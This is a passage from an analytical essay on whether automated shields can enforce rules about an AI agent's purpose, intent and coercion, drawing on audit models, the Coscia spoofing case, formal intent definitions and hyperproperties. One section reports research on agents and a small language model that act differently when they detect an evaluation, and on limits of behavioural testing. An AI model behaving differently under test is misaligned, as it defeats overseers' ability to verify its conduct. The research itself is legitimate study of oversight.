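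The paper's example is an advertising network that may not use a visitor's gender for marketing. One advertisement scores 9 with women and 3 with men, another scores the reverse, and a third scores 7 with everybody. If half the visitors are women and the network ignores gender, the third is the best choice, since the others average 6. But the network might instead choose the third because its advertiser pays the largest kickback, and the record would be the same.

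Suppose the third advertisement comes in two equally effective versions, and the network shows one to women and the other to men. Both versions are optimal, so each choice passes the behaviorist test, even though the network has used the forbidden information and might be passing it on to someone else. Tschantz and colleagues reply that choosing the version by gender does nothing for marketing, so the network must be using gender for some other purpose. That reply is fair for a rule about marketing, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to forbid bribery, because a payment that sensibly buys advice can also buy the permit.

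### What the test takes for granted

Even a finding that rules out a purpose depends on the auditor's model. The hospital model assumes that a second opinion never improves a diagnosis. Suppose it raises the diagnosis's value from 12 to 14. Whether the physician should send a clear X-ray to the practice then depends on the discount factor γ, which nobody can determine from a hospital log. If γ is 0.9, sending it is worth 0.9 × 14 = 12.6, more than the 12 for an immediate diagnosis, so the physician who looked guilty was right to send it. If γ is 0.8, sending it is worth only 11.2, and he looks guilty again.

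The auditor also needs to know whether the X-ray was clear. A log showing only that the physician took an X-ray, sent it and made a diagnosis is compatible with either a clear or an unclear X-ray. One of these fits treatment, so the auditor can't rule anything out from the log. Only someone with medical training could label the X-ray as clear or unclear, and in the example that person is the suspect.

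Building such a model takes a lot of work even when the facts are known. Tschantz and colleagues used their program to study when physicians may look up records in a regional store that they may use only for treatment. A physician could spend the same time studying medical literature, which helps all patients a little. In several models where each patient had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the next to seek care, reading a patient's record counted as treatment only if it improved that patient's care about 9,700 times as much as studying would. Managers could turn this into an ordinary rule that physicians may read a record only if they have reason to think the patient is much more likely than average to come in. But a model with just three patients had 16,250 states, and testing one record against it took between 4 and 70 minutes.

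Assuming that people plan optimally causes errors in both directions. An honest physician who plans badly can fail the test for treatment, and the auditor will then investigate him needlessly. Under a "not for" rule, a physician who seeks profit inefficiently can fail the test for profit and so appear innocent. For example, under the original profit rewards, where the fee is paid on sending, the physician in the second record appears not to be seeking profit merely because he went on to finish the diagnosis. A failed test may therefore reflect another purpose, a different view of the situation, or incompetence.

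Finally, the test considers one purpose at a time, but most people have several. The usual model is a weighted average of the rewards. Suppose the physician weights profit by w and treatment by 1 − w, with γ = 0.9 and the fee paid on diagnosis. For a clear X-ray, an immediate diagnosis is worth 12(1 − w), and sending it first is worth 0.9 × [12(1 − w) + 9w]. Sending is better only if w is above about 0.13. A physician who weights profit at 10 per cent therefore leaves the same records as one who gives it no weight. At 20 per cent, he sends clear X-rays, and the auditor can catch him.

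Under a counterfactual test, the referral in the first of these cases would not count as being for profit, since he would have made it anyway. Tschantz and colleagues find that this test fails. Their example is a man in Philadelphia with a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. He would prefer to drive to either, but has time for both only if he flies. Without the meeting he would have driven to Washington, and without the lecture he would not have gone there at all, so his flight to Washington seems to be for both purposes. By the same reasoning, so does his flight to New York, yet it would be strange if the conference in Washington had to pay for that flight. They leave the problem open, and suggest that people do not plan by averaging their purposes.

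Purposes are easier to tell apart when they come one after another. If Yahoo renames a games site for marketing reasons and then has to tell its users, including children, about the new address, the message is for customer service and does not break a promise not to contact children for marketing. Judging this requires knowing which decision came first and what the company intended at each stage. In bribery, mixed purposes are probably normal, since a consultant who passes on a bribe has good reason to give some real advice as well.

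### What people mean by "purpose"

A definition of purpose is of little use if the people who write and read rules mean something else by the word. Some earlier software treated an action as for a purpose if it furthered that purpose, which is easier to observe than a plan. Tschantz and colleagues compared this definition with the plan-based one in a survey.

Participants read about a hospital that shares records with outside specialists only for the purpose of treatment. A case worker makes a plan that includes sending a patient's record to a specialist. The story's four versions differed in whether the plan's sole goal was to treat the patient or to reduce the hospital's costs, and in whether the specialist succeeded. Each participant read all four in random order and said whether the case worker had obeyed the rule. The researchers recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk for 50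 cents each, received 207 completed surveys, and excluded 20 people who got more than one factual question about the stories wrong.

| Goal of the plan | Treatment | Obeyed the rule | Don't know | Broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| treat the patient | succeeded | 182 | 2 | 3 |
| treat the patient | failed | 177 | 2 | 8 |
| reduce costs | succeeded | 45 | 9 | 133 |
| reduce costs | failed | 31 | 9 | 147 |

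The case worker's plan affected people's judgments of whether he had obeyed the rule far more than the outcome did. When he planned for treatment and the treatment failed, 95 per cent still said he had obeyed it. When he planned to save money and the patient got better, 71 per cent said he had broken it. The outcome made some difference, as 45 people accepted the cost-saving plan when it succeeded and 31 when it failed.

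In the two rows where treatment succeeded, the case worker sends the same record to the same specialist with the same result, and only his purpose differs. The share of participants who think he obeyed the rule is 97 per cent in one row and 24 per cent in the other. It seems that most people judge identical records differently when the purposes differ.

The survey has some weaknesses. Every story mentioned the plan, which may have led participants to think about plans, as Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge. About one participant in six accepted the cost-saving plan even when it failed to help the patient, which neither definition predicts. The participants also knew the case worker's goal because they read it in the story, but no log would have included it.

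### Spoofing and the intent to cancel

Since 2010, US commodities law has banned "spoofing", which Congress defined as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission's guidance on the ban, quotes this wording. Bids and offers are very simple, fully recorded actions, but whether one counts as spoofing depends on what the trader intended.

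A spoofer who wants to sell a few contracts at a high price places large buy orders to push the price up, planning to cancel them. Other traders see what looks like heavy demand, the price rises, the small sell order goes through, and the spoofer cancels the large orders. Honest traders also cancel orders constantly, because prices move or news arrives. So if a trader bids for 50 contracts and withdraws the bid half a second later, the exchange's record of the order and the cancellation is the same whether or not the trader was spoofing. The offence is placing an order with the intent to cancel it, so by the statute's wording an order that somebody unexpectedly fills can be spoofing too.

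Michael Coscia's appeal depended on how such an intent can be proved. Judge Ripple's opinion for a federal appeals court, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes the scheme. For about ten weeks in 2011, Coscia used two programs that placed small orders on one side of the market and large orders on the other. In one round with copper futures, the programs sold five contracts and bought five back at a slightly lower price within about two-thirds of a second. He repeated this tens of thousands of times and made 1.4 million dollars. A jury convicted him, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

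Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98 per cent of their orders and that nothing tangible distinguished his intent from theirs. His objection has some force for a single order. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 99.92 per cent of his large orders went unfilled. If 98 per cent of genuine orders and 99.92 per cent of spoofed orders go unfilled, one unfilled order multiplies the odds of spoofing by 0.9992 / 0.98, or about 1.02. But a thousand unfilled orders in a row, if they are independent, multiply the odds by about 270 million.

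The prosecution compared Coscia's trading with that of other traders. The exchange filled 35.61 per cent of his small orders but 0.08 per cent of his large ones. Most traders use one order size and have one cancellation rate. Of his large orders, 0.57 per cent stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65 per cent for other high-frequency traders. His average order was about 16 times the size of his average trade, while the ratio for other traders was between 0.91 and 2.64.

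These figures are strong evidence, but they do not define the offence. The calculation above compares only cancellation rates, and an honest trader who was unusually nervous about large positions could produce the same numbers. If Congress had banned filling fewer than 1 per cent of one's large orders, this trader would be guilty and a spoofer who let 2 per cent fill would be innocent. Ripple makes a similar point about proof, noting that no single piece of evidence "necessarily establishes spoofing" and that the jury could infer intent from all of it together.

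The jury also had evidence about the strategy itself, which auditors rarely get. Coscia's programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as one of them began to fill, or once the small orders had gone through. That is a poor strategy for anyone who wants the large orders to trade, so it is strong evidence against the innocent purpose. But cancellation conditions are not suspicious in themselves. A fill-or-kill order, which is legal, is cancelled unless it can be filled completely at once. Ripple distinguishes the two by what the trader intends when placing the order, since a fill-or-kill order is meant to trade if it can, while Coscia's large orders were never meant to trade. The programmer who built the system helped establish this by testifying that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy".

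Evidence of this sort does not always persuade a jury. According to a law firm's review, *Anti-Spoofing Enforcement 2018 Year in Review* (2019), the next criminal spoofing case to reach trial ended in an acquittal. An exchange using a shield to stop spoofing would have much less evidence than either jury, because it would have to decide before accepting each order. Coscia's first large order came before there was any pattern to detect, but if he already meant to cancel it, it was as illegal as the hundreds of thousands that followed.

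## Formal definitions of intent and the information they require

The jury in Coscia's trial had to decide what he intended without a mathematical definition of intent. Computer scientists have defined intent mathematically in more than one way, so it is wrong to say that no formula can express it, or that a shield cannot enforce a ban on bribery because intent is too vague for formal rules. Whether a shield can use these definitions depends on the inputs they require.

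### What the agent would do if the outcome were assured

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, build their definition of intent on causal models. A causal model is a set of variables in which each variable, except the background variables, has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes. The values of the background variables therefore determine the values of all the others. To work out what would have happened if somebody had changed a variable, one replaces its equation with a fixed value and recomputes the rest.

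In a small model of the café, A is 1 if the agent pays the consultant and 0 if it doesn't, K is 1 if the owner gets advice, and F is 1 if the consultant's brother favours the application. If both results follow from the payment, the equations are K = A and F = A. Fixing F at 1 while A is 0 describes a world in which the brother favours the application even though the agent didn't pay.

The agent may be unsure which model and background values are correct, so it assigns a probability to each combination. It also has a utility function, which gives a number to every complete set of values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

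Their idea is that an agent acts in order to affect an outcome if, were that outcome assured anyway, it would have no reason left to act. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of action a. Let EU(a′; O as under a) be the expected utility of doing a′ instead, while the variables in the set O keep the values that a would have given them. The agent intends to affect O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ for which

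EU(a) ≤ max EU(a′; O′ as under a)

and no smaller set within O′ meets the same condition. The maximum is over a reference set, REF(a), of other actions.

Suppose the fee is $4,000, and an honest agent values the advice at $10,000 and the brother's favour at nothing. Paying is then worth $6,000 to the agent. If the advice were assured, not paying would be worth more, at $10,000, so the agent intends to affect whether the owner gets advice. If only the favour were assured, not paying would be worth less, at $0, so the agent does not intend to affect the favour. For an agent with the opposite values, the results are reversed. Both agents make the same payment and leave the same record, but the definition distinguishes them because it takes their utilities as input.

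Sets of outcomes matter because people often act for several reasons. An agent that values the advice and the favour at 5 each also gets 6 from paying. If either one were guaranteed without payment, not paying would be worth 5, so the agent would still pay. The agent would stop paying only if both were guaranteed, which would make not paying worth 10, so it intends both. The condition about smaller sets excludes results that make no difference, such as a thank-you card that the consultant sends to every client.

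The reference set is more troublesome. Suppose an agent values the advice at 10 and the favour at 3, so that paying the fee of 4 is worth 9 overall. If the alternative is hiring nobody, the agent intends only the advice, because assured advice without the fee would be worth 10 and an assured favour only 3. If the alternative is another consultant, who charges the same for the same advice but has no useful brother, the same agent intends only the favour, because that option is worth 6, or 9 if the favour were assured.

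Including both alternatives in the reference set gives both intentions here, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found cases in which a larger set removes an intention that the agent plainly has. They suggest comparing an action with the natural default, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. In one of their examples, a man saves one person when he could have saved two others by sacrificing his new shoes. The definition identifies that he also intended to spare the shoes only if the reference set includes saving the two. So even a fully mathematical definition needs somebody to decide which alternatives the agent should have considered.

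### The video recommender

An agent can intend to affect something without intending the outcome. A surgeon who attempts a risky operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but if the patient dies, the surgeon did not intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition for particular outcomes. An agent intends to bring about the value o of a variable O if it intends to affect O, if o is possible given its action, and if no other possible value of O has a higher expected utility.

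In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) reject the last condition. Their example is a system that recommends videos and earns utility when the user watches. The system knows whether the user likes comedy or drama. It can show a video of the kind the user likes or an addictive one, and the user will watch either. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the system even more utility.

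Suppose the system always shows addictive videos, and earns 1 if the user watches, 0 if the user switches off, and 5 if the user falls asleep. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the system intends to bring about only the user falling asleep, because that is the best possible outcome. Yet the system cannot influence whether the user falls asleep, and it shows addictive videos to keep the user watching.

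Ward and colleagues avoid this by fixing outcomes only in certain settings, where a setting is one full assignment of background values. Let π be the agent's policy, π̂ an alternative from the reference set, Y a set of variables and W the settings in which their outcomes are assured. The agent intentionally causes the outcomes of Y in the settings W if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y as under π in the settings W]

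and no smaller choice of Y or W will do. (Outcomes that are only part of the agent's reason count as well, as before.)

If the user falls asleep 10 per cent of the time, the addictive policy earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Suppose the alternative is to show whichever kind of video the user dislikes, which earns 0.5, all of it from sleeping users. Guaranteeing that every waking user watches would raise this to 1.4, matching the addictive policy, so the system intentionally causes waking users to watch. Sleeping users don't affect the comparison because they contribute 0.5 under both policies.

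This seems the better account, since people often aim at outcomes that are not the best they could hope for. But it also depends on the reference set. Suppose the only alternative is the helpful policy of showing what the user likes, which also earns 1.4. The inequality then holds even if no outcome is guaranteed, so under this account the system intends nothing, even though it is showing addictive videos.

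### Foresight, side effects and the law

Courts have their own tests for intent, and a definition that ignores them would be little use for enforcing a legal ban. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) lists requirements for a definition, drawn mainly from English criminal law. To intend a result, an agent must foresee that its action can cause it, but need not think the result likely. For example, an assassin who tries a very long shot and happens to hit still intended to kill.

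The agent's own beliefs determine what it foresaw. In an old philosophical example that Ward and colleagues use, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, loses control of the car because he is nervous, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he did not intend to kill him in this way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was.

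Intent also does not depend on success. Someone who plants a fake bomb that undercover police sold him as real intends an explosion just as much as someone whose bomb works. And anyone who intends an end also intends the necessary means. Ashton cites an English case from 1960 in which a man bribed a mayor to try to expose corruption. The court held that he intended to corrupt a public official, whatever he hoped to achieve.

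Ashton separates three kinds of intent. Direct intent requires that the agent had a choice, could foresee the result and aimed at it. Where there is no explicit aim, Ashton treats the third condition as met if the agent had an alternative that it foresaw was less likely to cause the result. Taken literally, this covers far too much, because an honest agent that knew about the brother could have hired someone else and so would count as directly intending his favour.

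Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent does not want but knows are practically certain. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, uses an example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. The owner of a plane puts a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will die if it explodes. Ashton gives the insurance money a utility of 100 and going shopping instead a utility of 1. Suppose the owner's dislike of the deaths counts for −10.

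Planting a reliable bomb is then worth 90. If the insurance money were assured, going shopping would be worth 101, so the owner intends to collect the money. If the deaths were assured but not the money, shopping would be worth −9, so by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's test he does not intend the deaths. Few people would accept that as a defence, and English law does not. Ashton therefore adds that the agent obliquely intends a side effect if, by its own estimate, either of these holds for a threshold C close to 1:

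P(side effect | action) > C

P(side effect | action and intended result) > C

If the bomb is reliable, the deaths meet both conditions. If it has a 1.5 per cent chance of exploding, they fail the first condition but still meet the second, because the passengers are certainly dead if the owner gets his money. Without the second condition, the bomb's unreliability would excuse the owner.

The verdict can change in the same way in the café example. An agent that pays only for advice, but is practically certain that the brother will favour the application in return, intends the favour obliquely but not directly. Whoever writes the ban has to choose which kind of intent it covers before anyone can turn it into a formula.

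Ulterior intent is the intent to do something later. It requires a foreseeable situation in which the agent would intend the result, and a present commitment to act if that situation arises. Coscia's programs fit this definition well because they placed large orders with the conditions for cancelling them already written in. Ashton points out that an AI system with a fixed policy is arguably committed to everything the policy prescribes, so releasing one that would commit a crime in some foreseeable situation might already amount to an attempt.

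### Inputs that no external label supplies

Each of these definitions needs information about the agent as well as about the world.

| Definition | Agent's beliefs | Agent's preferences | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner: intent to affect | probabilities over causal models | utility of every possible world | other actions, with the outcome assured |
| Ward and colleagues: intentionally causing | the agent's own causal model | utility | other policies, with the outcome assured in some settings |
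| Ashton: direct intent | what the agent foresees | an aim, or a substitute for one | other actions it could have chosen |
| Ashton: oblique intent | what the agent thinks practically certain | only that it intends some other result | none beyond that needed to establish the other intent |

None of these inputs is a label on the external state. In the café model, A, K and F have the same values whether the agent pays for the advice or the favour, and only the utilities differ. The comparisons are a further difficulty because they concern what the agent would have done in a run that never took place. For a similar reason, Schneider's monitors could not enforce information-flow policies.

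Intent can be formally defined, but not as an unsafe-state predicate over the agent's surroundings. An engineer could add the agent's beliefs and utilities to the state and define intent as a condition on the larger state. But the shield would then need those beliefs and utilities as labels, which would undercut much of its appeal, since a shield is supposed to work even when nobody understands the agent's reasoning.

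Some agents may lack the inputs these definitions require. Ashton notes that a utility function of this kind must cover situations that make no sense, such as an insurance payout for a plane that never exploded. Some learning algorithms also choose actions without explicitly predicting their results, so an engineer might find no forecast to inspect.

### Running the agent again

Engineers can run an AI system again in an altered situation and compare what it does, whereas nobody can rerun Coscia's 2011 trading with one fact changed. Comparing the runs is the best reply to the worry about hidden inputs, because it might reveal intent without reading the system's beliefs or utilities.

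Ward and colleagues turn the idea into a behavioural definition. Let Γ be a function that gives the agent's policy for every altered version M′ of the causal model M. The agent behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome changes the policy, so that Γ(M′) ≠ Γ(M), and if, as before, no smaller change would do. They prove that this agrees with their definition based on beliefs and utilities if the agent chooses optimally in every altered situation and departs from the alternative policy only when it strictly gains. Testers also need the same causal model as the agent.

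As a first illustration, they reinterpret earlier experiments with *CoinRun*, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it kept going to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin.

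The other illustrations use GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 advised him to chew a 325-milligram tablet unless he was allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended the user to get medical help.

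They also instructed GPT-4 to make a user say "banana". It dropped hints about a long yellow fruit, stopped when the user mentioned a banana, and continued when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first steered the conversation towards monkeys, then changed its approach once the user had said "monkey". By the behavioural test, it also intended to make the user say "monkey".

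These 2024 results are individual exchanges with GPT-4. The paper reports no repeated trials or success rates, so it does not show how often the test gives the right answer.

In one of the exchanges, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or the word "C-4" may have changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make C-4.

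The café owner would face a similar problem if she gave her agent the same invoice with a note that the terrace permit had already been granted. An agent that was paying for the brother's favour would no longer hire the consultant, but an honest agent wouldn't either, because advice on an application is useless once the permit is granted. The earlier calculation avoided this problem by treating the advice as valuable in itself. Guaranteeing only the brother's help would also fail to distinguish the two agents, because an honest agent would not need advice on an application that was certain to succeed.

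A better test would be to tell the agent that the brother has left the licensing office. An honest agent should still want the advice, while a dishonest one should lose interest. But this test rules out an outcome instead of guaranteeing it. The owner would also think of it only if she already suspected the brother, so the method works best for someone who already has a good idea of what the agent might intend.

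### What a finite set of tests leaves open

Even well-chosen reruns cover only some of the situations an agent will meet. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when tests of this kind can identify an agent's underlying disposition, meaning how it would behave in every possible situation. The paper's central theorem has three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behavior in only a finite set of interaction histories.
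- The agent can respond to signals that are correlated with being under test.
- There are two different dispositions that lead to the same behavior in all the tested histories and to different behavior elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no test based on that behavior alone can determine which disposition the agent has, because every possible set of test results is as likely under one disposition as under the other. This proof applies the argument from identical records to dispositions instead of payments.

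The theorem depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which comes close to stating the conclusion. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. The tests may be enough where engineers have good reason to rule out the second disposition, for instance because the agent is too simple to tell a test from real use. How much the theorem matters in practice depends on whether such pairs of dispositions are realistic.

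Santos-Grueiro gives an example in a simulated grid with lava. Guardrails were visible in every test layout but only half the time in later use. One agent always avoided the lava, while the other took a risky shortcut when there were few guardrails. Across 100,000 runs each, the first agent's failure rate rose from 0.009 per cent in testing to 0.024 per cent in later use, while the second's rose from 0.008 to 48.4 per cent.

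The agents in the grid were artificial, so Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment. The model made no errors on new prompts, but it printed the right label in only 459 of 2,880 cases when Santos-Grueiro reworded the announcements. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce a model that behaves differently when tested, although this one had learned little more than the exact wording. It does not show how often such models arise unintentionally.

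Making tests resemble real use helps. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on how far an agent's behavior can differ between the two:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and real use in the probability of any action or set of actions, and I is the amount of information that the agent's observations carry about whether it is being tested. If I is 0.02 (in natural-logarithm units), V is at most 0.2, so an agent that never pays bribes in tests could still pay them in up to 20 per cent of real cases. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent requires an I of at most 0.00005. An owner might get close to that by replaying genuine invoices, but only if nothing else about the replay reveals that it is a test.

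Another option is to use the system's internal activity as evidence, since two dispositions that produce the same test results may still involve different computations. Santos-Grueiro considers this promising but does not claim that current methods can guarantee anything. Ashton quotes an English trial judge who told jurors that they could not take the top off a man's head to see his intent. An AI system's internal activity can be inspected, but somebody would still have to interpret it.

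### The owner's intent and the consultant's

Even if all of this succeeds and the owner's agent turns out to have an honest purpose, the payment might still be a bribe, because other parties' intent matters too. The owner may know about the brother but tell the agent only to hire this consultant for advice on the application. The agent would then pass every rerun, because it intends to get advice, while the owner intends to buy the permit. Ashton notes that the law already deals with people who use others as unwitting tools, and that an owner who deliberately uses an algorithm to commit a crime is guilty in the same way.

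Even when a program makes the decision, a court may look for intent in a person. In *Quoine v B2C2* (Singapore Court of Appeal, 2020), a trading program sold at about 250 times the going rate after a cryptocurrency exchange lost access to its market data. The program's author had set that price nine months earlier so that the program could operate safely without that data. The exchange argued that the trades were void because the other side knew they were based on a mistake. Since the program always gave the same output for the same input, the court asked what its author had known and intended when he wrote it. Rerunning the program would have confirmed that it offered the price, but not why he chose it.

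The consultant also has intentions. She may take the 4,000 dollars as payment for an hour's work or as her family's price for the permit, and the agent may not know which. Rerunning the agent with different invoices or a different brother would show only how the agent responds, and the owner cannot rerun the consultant to find out what she intended.

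## Coercion and the comparison with what would otherwise have happened

The café owner also told her agent not to coerce suppliers. Coercion involves a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, so even a full account of what everyone intended would not settle whether the agent had obeyed. A robber who wants a wallet and a shopkeeper who wants payment for a coat both announce what will happen if they don't get the money, but only the robber leaves a person who refuses worse off than she would otherwise have been.

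### Nozick's conditions

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from an essay that Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version of his analysis, in which P coerces Q if and only if six conditions hold:

1. P aims to keep Q from doing some action A.
2. P communicates a claim to Q.
3. According to the claim, if Q does A, P will bring about a consequence that makes A less attractive to Q than not doing A.
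4. Q finds the claim credible.
5. Q does not do A.
6. Q refrains partly in order to make that consequence less likely.

In a mugging, the action A is keeping the wallet. A recording would show that conditions 2 and 5 were met, and condition 3 too if the robber spoke plainly, but the other conditions concern what the two people had in mind. *Coercion*, Kiener's entry for another philosophical encyclopedia, describes a victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over the money out of pity. On Nozick's account, the robber has not coerced him.

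A shield also has a problem with conditions 5 and 6, because it must allow or block a message before anyone has responded to it. The owner can avoid this problem by banning attempts at coercion. Some philosophers already treat coercion as a technique that may fail.

### Threats, offers and baselines

The six conditions do not yet distinguish the robber from the shopkeeper. Both make a proposal of the form "P will bring about C if and only if Q does A". The Stanford entry points out that a robber and a drug company could both say "Your money or your life", but the company might be offering to save a patient.

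The usual way to tell a threat from an offer is to take whichever of the proposal's two outcomes the recipient likes less and compare it with a baseline, which is the situation she would be in if nobody had made the proposal. If the outcome is worse than the baseline, the proposal is a threat. Otherwise it is an offer. The robber's victim would normally keep her wallet and stay unharmed, so the robber is threatening her. A customer who turns down a holiday package goes without a holiday, but he had no free holiday coming to him anyway, so the package is an offer.

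Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen, and the two differ in his best-known example. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, whatever the slave does. One day he says he will skip the next day's beating if and only if the slave does A. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses gets his usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should be beating him.

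Nozick's solution is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers. The slave would rather live in a world where nobody beats him, so the proposal is a threat. In Nozick's other case, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* summarize, a dealer tells an addict who regularly buys from him that he will stop selling him drugs unless the addict assaults somebody. The addict, by contrast, presumably prefers the usual course of events, in which he gets his drugs, even though the dealer has no duty to supply them. The solution gives plausible answers in both cases, but it requires a checker to know another fact about somebody's mind.

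Even "what would otherwise have happened" can be ambiguous. Suppose a man is drowning, and a stranger in the only boat nearby says she will pull him out for 10,000 dollars. If she had never come along, he would have drowned, so by that comparison she has made him an offer. But if boat owners on this lake normally rescue people for free, he could have expected a free rescue, and compared with that, her proposal is a threat.

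By the moral baseline, whether her offer is coercive depends on whether she has a duty to save him. On his blog, Sanchez considers someone who finds a man injured in a crevasse and will help only if he signs over his life savings. Most people think there is a duty to rescue in such extreme circumstances, and if so, the demand is coercive. Hardly anyone would deny that the woman in the boat had this duty if she were a lifeguard at work. Her duty is less clear if the rescue would put her own life at risk. A record of the price, his promise to pay and the rescue could be the same in all these cases.

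### What each baseline asks a checker to know

Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is the standard defence of a moral baseline. Wertheimer asks whether the proposer, if refused, would make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, which often means violating her rights, and whether the proposal leaves her no reasonable choice but to give in. The second answer depends on what the proposer demands. Someone threatened with a beating might have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, yet could still reasonably refuse to commit murder.

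A predictive baseline needs only a forecast, which an engineer might hope to get from past data. Suppose the café has bought coffee from the same roaster every month for a year. In May, the agent writes that it will not order for June unless the roaster cuts its price by 10 per cent. The roaster cuts the price and the agent orders.

The record does not show whether the café would have ordered at the old price if the agent had not sent the message, or was about to change roasters anyway. It also does not show whether the owner had promised the roaster, in conversation, to keep buying at that price through the summer.

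| Facts outside the record | Predictive baseline | Moral baseline |
|---|---|---|
| would have ordered; had promised | threat | threat |
| would have ordered; had not promised | threat | offer |
| would have changed roasters; had promised | offer | threat |
| would have changed roasters; had not promised | offer | offer |

All four cases leave the same record, and whichever baseline the owner chooses, two of them are threats. If only such threats count as coercion, either baseline produces matched pairs, in which the records are identical but only one case is coercion.

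The second row also contains a well-known objection to predictive baselines. A lecture handout, *Coercion* (2026), gives the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's example of a merchant who raises his prices. His customers are worse off than they expected, but he has only made them a worse offer. A regular customer who asks for a discount and is prepared to walk away is in much the same position as the merchant, and an owner who banned such requests would be banning ordinary bargaining.

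The moral baseline handles bargaining better, but it needs different information. A recording of the conversation would show that the owner made the promise, but not whether the promise was still binding if the roaster had since delivered two sacks of stale beans. Somebody has to judge that, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree.

Other accounts of coercion change the comparison or try to do without it. David Zimmerman imagines an employer who offers very low pay to a destitute person on an island, while preventing anyone from building a boat to leave. The job is better than starving, but Zimmerman compares it with what the worker could have had if the employer had not interfered. To apply this comparison, a checker would need a history of the interference and an estimate of how the worker would have fared on the mainland.

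Kiener describes two accounts that avoid baselines. Joel Feinberg looks at how harmful the person considers her alternatives and how much psychological pressure she is under. Scott Anderson looks at whether someone uses a large difference in power to restrict what another person can do. Differences in power may well be easier to observe than broken duties. But accounts without a moral test are meant to cover lawful coercion too, such as a police officer's "drop the gun or I will shoot". The café owner presumably wants her agent to be able to tell a supplier, "Deliver the beans we paid for, or we will sue." To allow this threat while banning wrongful pressure, she would again need a moral test.

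### Rules on sets of runs

A ban on leaking secrets, like a ban on coercion, requires comparing a run with other possible runs, so Schneider's monitors could not enforce it. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) presents a general theory of rules that require such comparisons.

A system can be modeled as the set T of all runs it can produce. A rule on single runs is a set P of permitted runs, and the system satisfies it if all its runs are in P (T ⊆ P). A hyperproperty is a set **H** of permitted systems, and the system satisfies it if T ∈ **H**. Whether a system satisfies a hyperproperty can therefore depend on how its runs compare with each other.

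One of their examples is a limit of one second on the mean response time over all runs. Suppose a system has ten possible runs with one request each, of which nine take half a second and one takes 3 seconds. The mean is 0.75 seconds, so the system complies. A system in which all ten runs take 3 seconds does not comply. The 3-second run is the same in both systems, so nothing in that run shows whether the system complies.

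Another is noninterference, which requires that secret inputs make no difference to what the public sees. In simplified form, for every run t in T there must be a run t′ in T with the same public events and no secret inputs. Removing runs can make a system violate a rule of this kind. Clarkson and Schneider describe a program that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen at random in a way that reveals nothing. If someone restricts the program so that it always outputs the secret bit, every remaining run was possible before, but the program now leaks. A shield also works by ruling out runs, so it can make a system violate noninterference, though this can never make a system violate an ordinary safety property.

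A ban on threats, with a predictive baseline, can take a similar form. Let u(t) be the roaster's profit for June in run t. The rule would be:

For all runs t and t′ in T that are identical up to the point where the agent might send its message, if the agent makes its proposal and the roaster refuses in t, but the agent makes no proposal in t′, then u(t) ≥ u(t′).

Suppose a June order at the usual price is worth 1,000 dollars to the roaster. If the café would have ordered anyway, then u(t) = 0 and u(t′) = 1,000, and the agent has broken the rule. If the café was about to change roasters, both values are 0 and the agent has complied. The formula uses only messages, refusals and money, but it separates two cases that leave the same record. This is consistent with the argument from identical records, which concerns only functions of the record. The new rule takes the whole set T as input, and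 T differs between the two cases.

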